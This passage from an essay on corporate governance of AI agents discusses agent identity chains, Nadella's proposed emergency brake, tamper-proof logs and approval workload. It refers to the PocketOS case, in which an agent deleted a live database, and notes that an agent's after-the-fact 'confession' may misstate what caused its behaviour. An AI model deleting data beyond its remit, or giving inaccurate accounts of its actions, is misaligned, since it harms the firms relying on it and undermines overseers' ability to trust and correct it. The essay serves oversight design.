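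According to Mondaq, the Singapore framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the supervisor is another agent, the company has to trace the chain of supervision to a person. Otherwise the executive could find that an agent reports to a second agent whose owner has left the company.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put more emphasis on stopping an agent that has already started. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants an "authorized person" to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. In an essay published in October, Nadella compares a model to an insider with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control, and he concludes that the controls should sit outside the model.

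Nadella also wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of what models do, to avoid letting any model check its own work, and to tell the people affected quickly when something fails. These measures would help an executive investigate. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published it as a confession. But a model's explanation may not match what caused its behaviour, so the logs are better evidence.

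An emergency brake would have been too slow to help PocketOS, but Nadella's advice to limit what a model can reach could have prevented the deletion, as could IMDA's rule about irreversible actions. The brake would be fast enough for a refund agent that makes small mistakes for six weeks, but the difficulty would be noticing that it was needed.

Nadella says that companies shouldn't rely solely on model makers' assurances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft sells security software as well as AI, so it would gain if customers bought more controls. The advice is still sound, because a supplier can't know which of a customer's files contain a forgotten access token. Nadella doesn't specify who the authorized person should be, so at a company with 500 agents, the accountable executive would have to decide that and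 make sure that someone with the authority is always on duty.

### Bottlenecks, small firms and bonuses

An executive who insisted on approving everything would become a bottleneck. If each of the 500 agents needed one change to its access every month, and each change took half an hour to consider, the executive would spend 250 hours a month on approvals. If owners decided the routine cases and sent the executive only the riskiest 5%, that would fall to 12.5 hours. The executive can set limits on what owners may decide, and the independent checker can review a random sample of routine cases to see whether owners are calling risky changes routine.

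A small firm can't fill four roles. PocketOS's founder would have had to be the owner, the executive and most of the committee. A firm's five agents would take 1,000 actions a day and, at the same error rate, cause a harm only about once every 100 days, but one deleted database could put the firm out of business. Technical limits can make up for some of the missing people, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it. The founder could also pay an outside engineer to spend half a day every few months looking for forgotten tokens and restoring a backup. A firm that can't afford even this should give its agents less access.

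The objection about pay is harder to answer. Suppose a chief AI officer earns a £100,000 bonus for launching 40 agents in a year, or £2,500 for each. Delaying one launch into January costs the officer £2,500, while any incident the delay prevents will never be recorded. An officer paid this way shouldn't decide whether an agent is safe enough to launch or restart. Under the European code for AI developers, a separate executive should monitor risk for the same reason.

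An executive who gets no credit for useful launches has a reason to block too many of them. The company could let the chief AI officer and the agent's owner argue for a launch, and have the chief operating officer or the head of risk decide after hearing the committee's objections. If the chief executive overrules that decision, the independent checker should tell the board.
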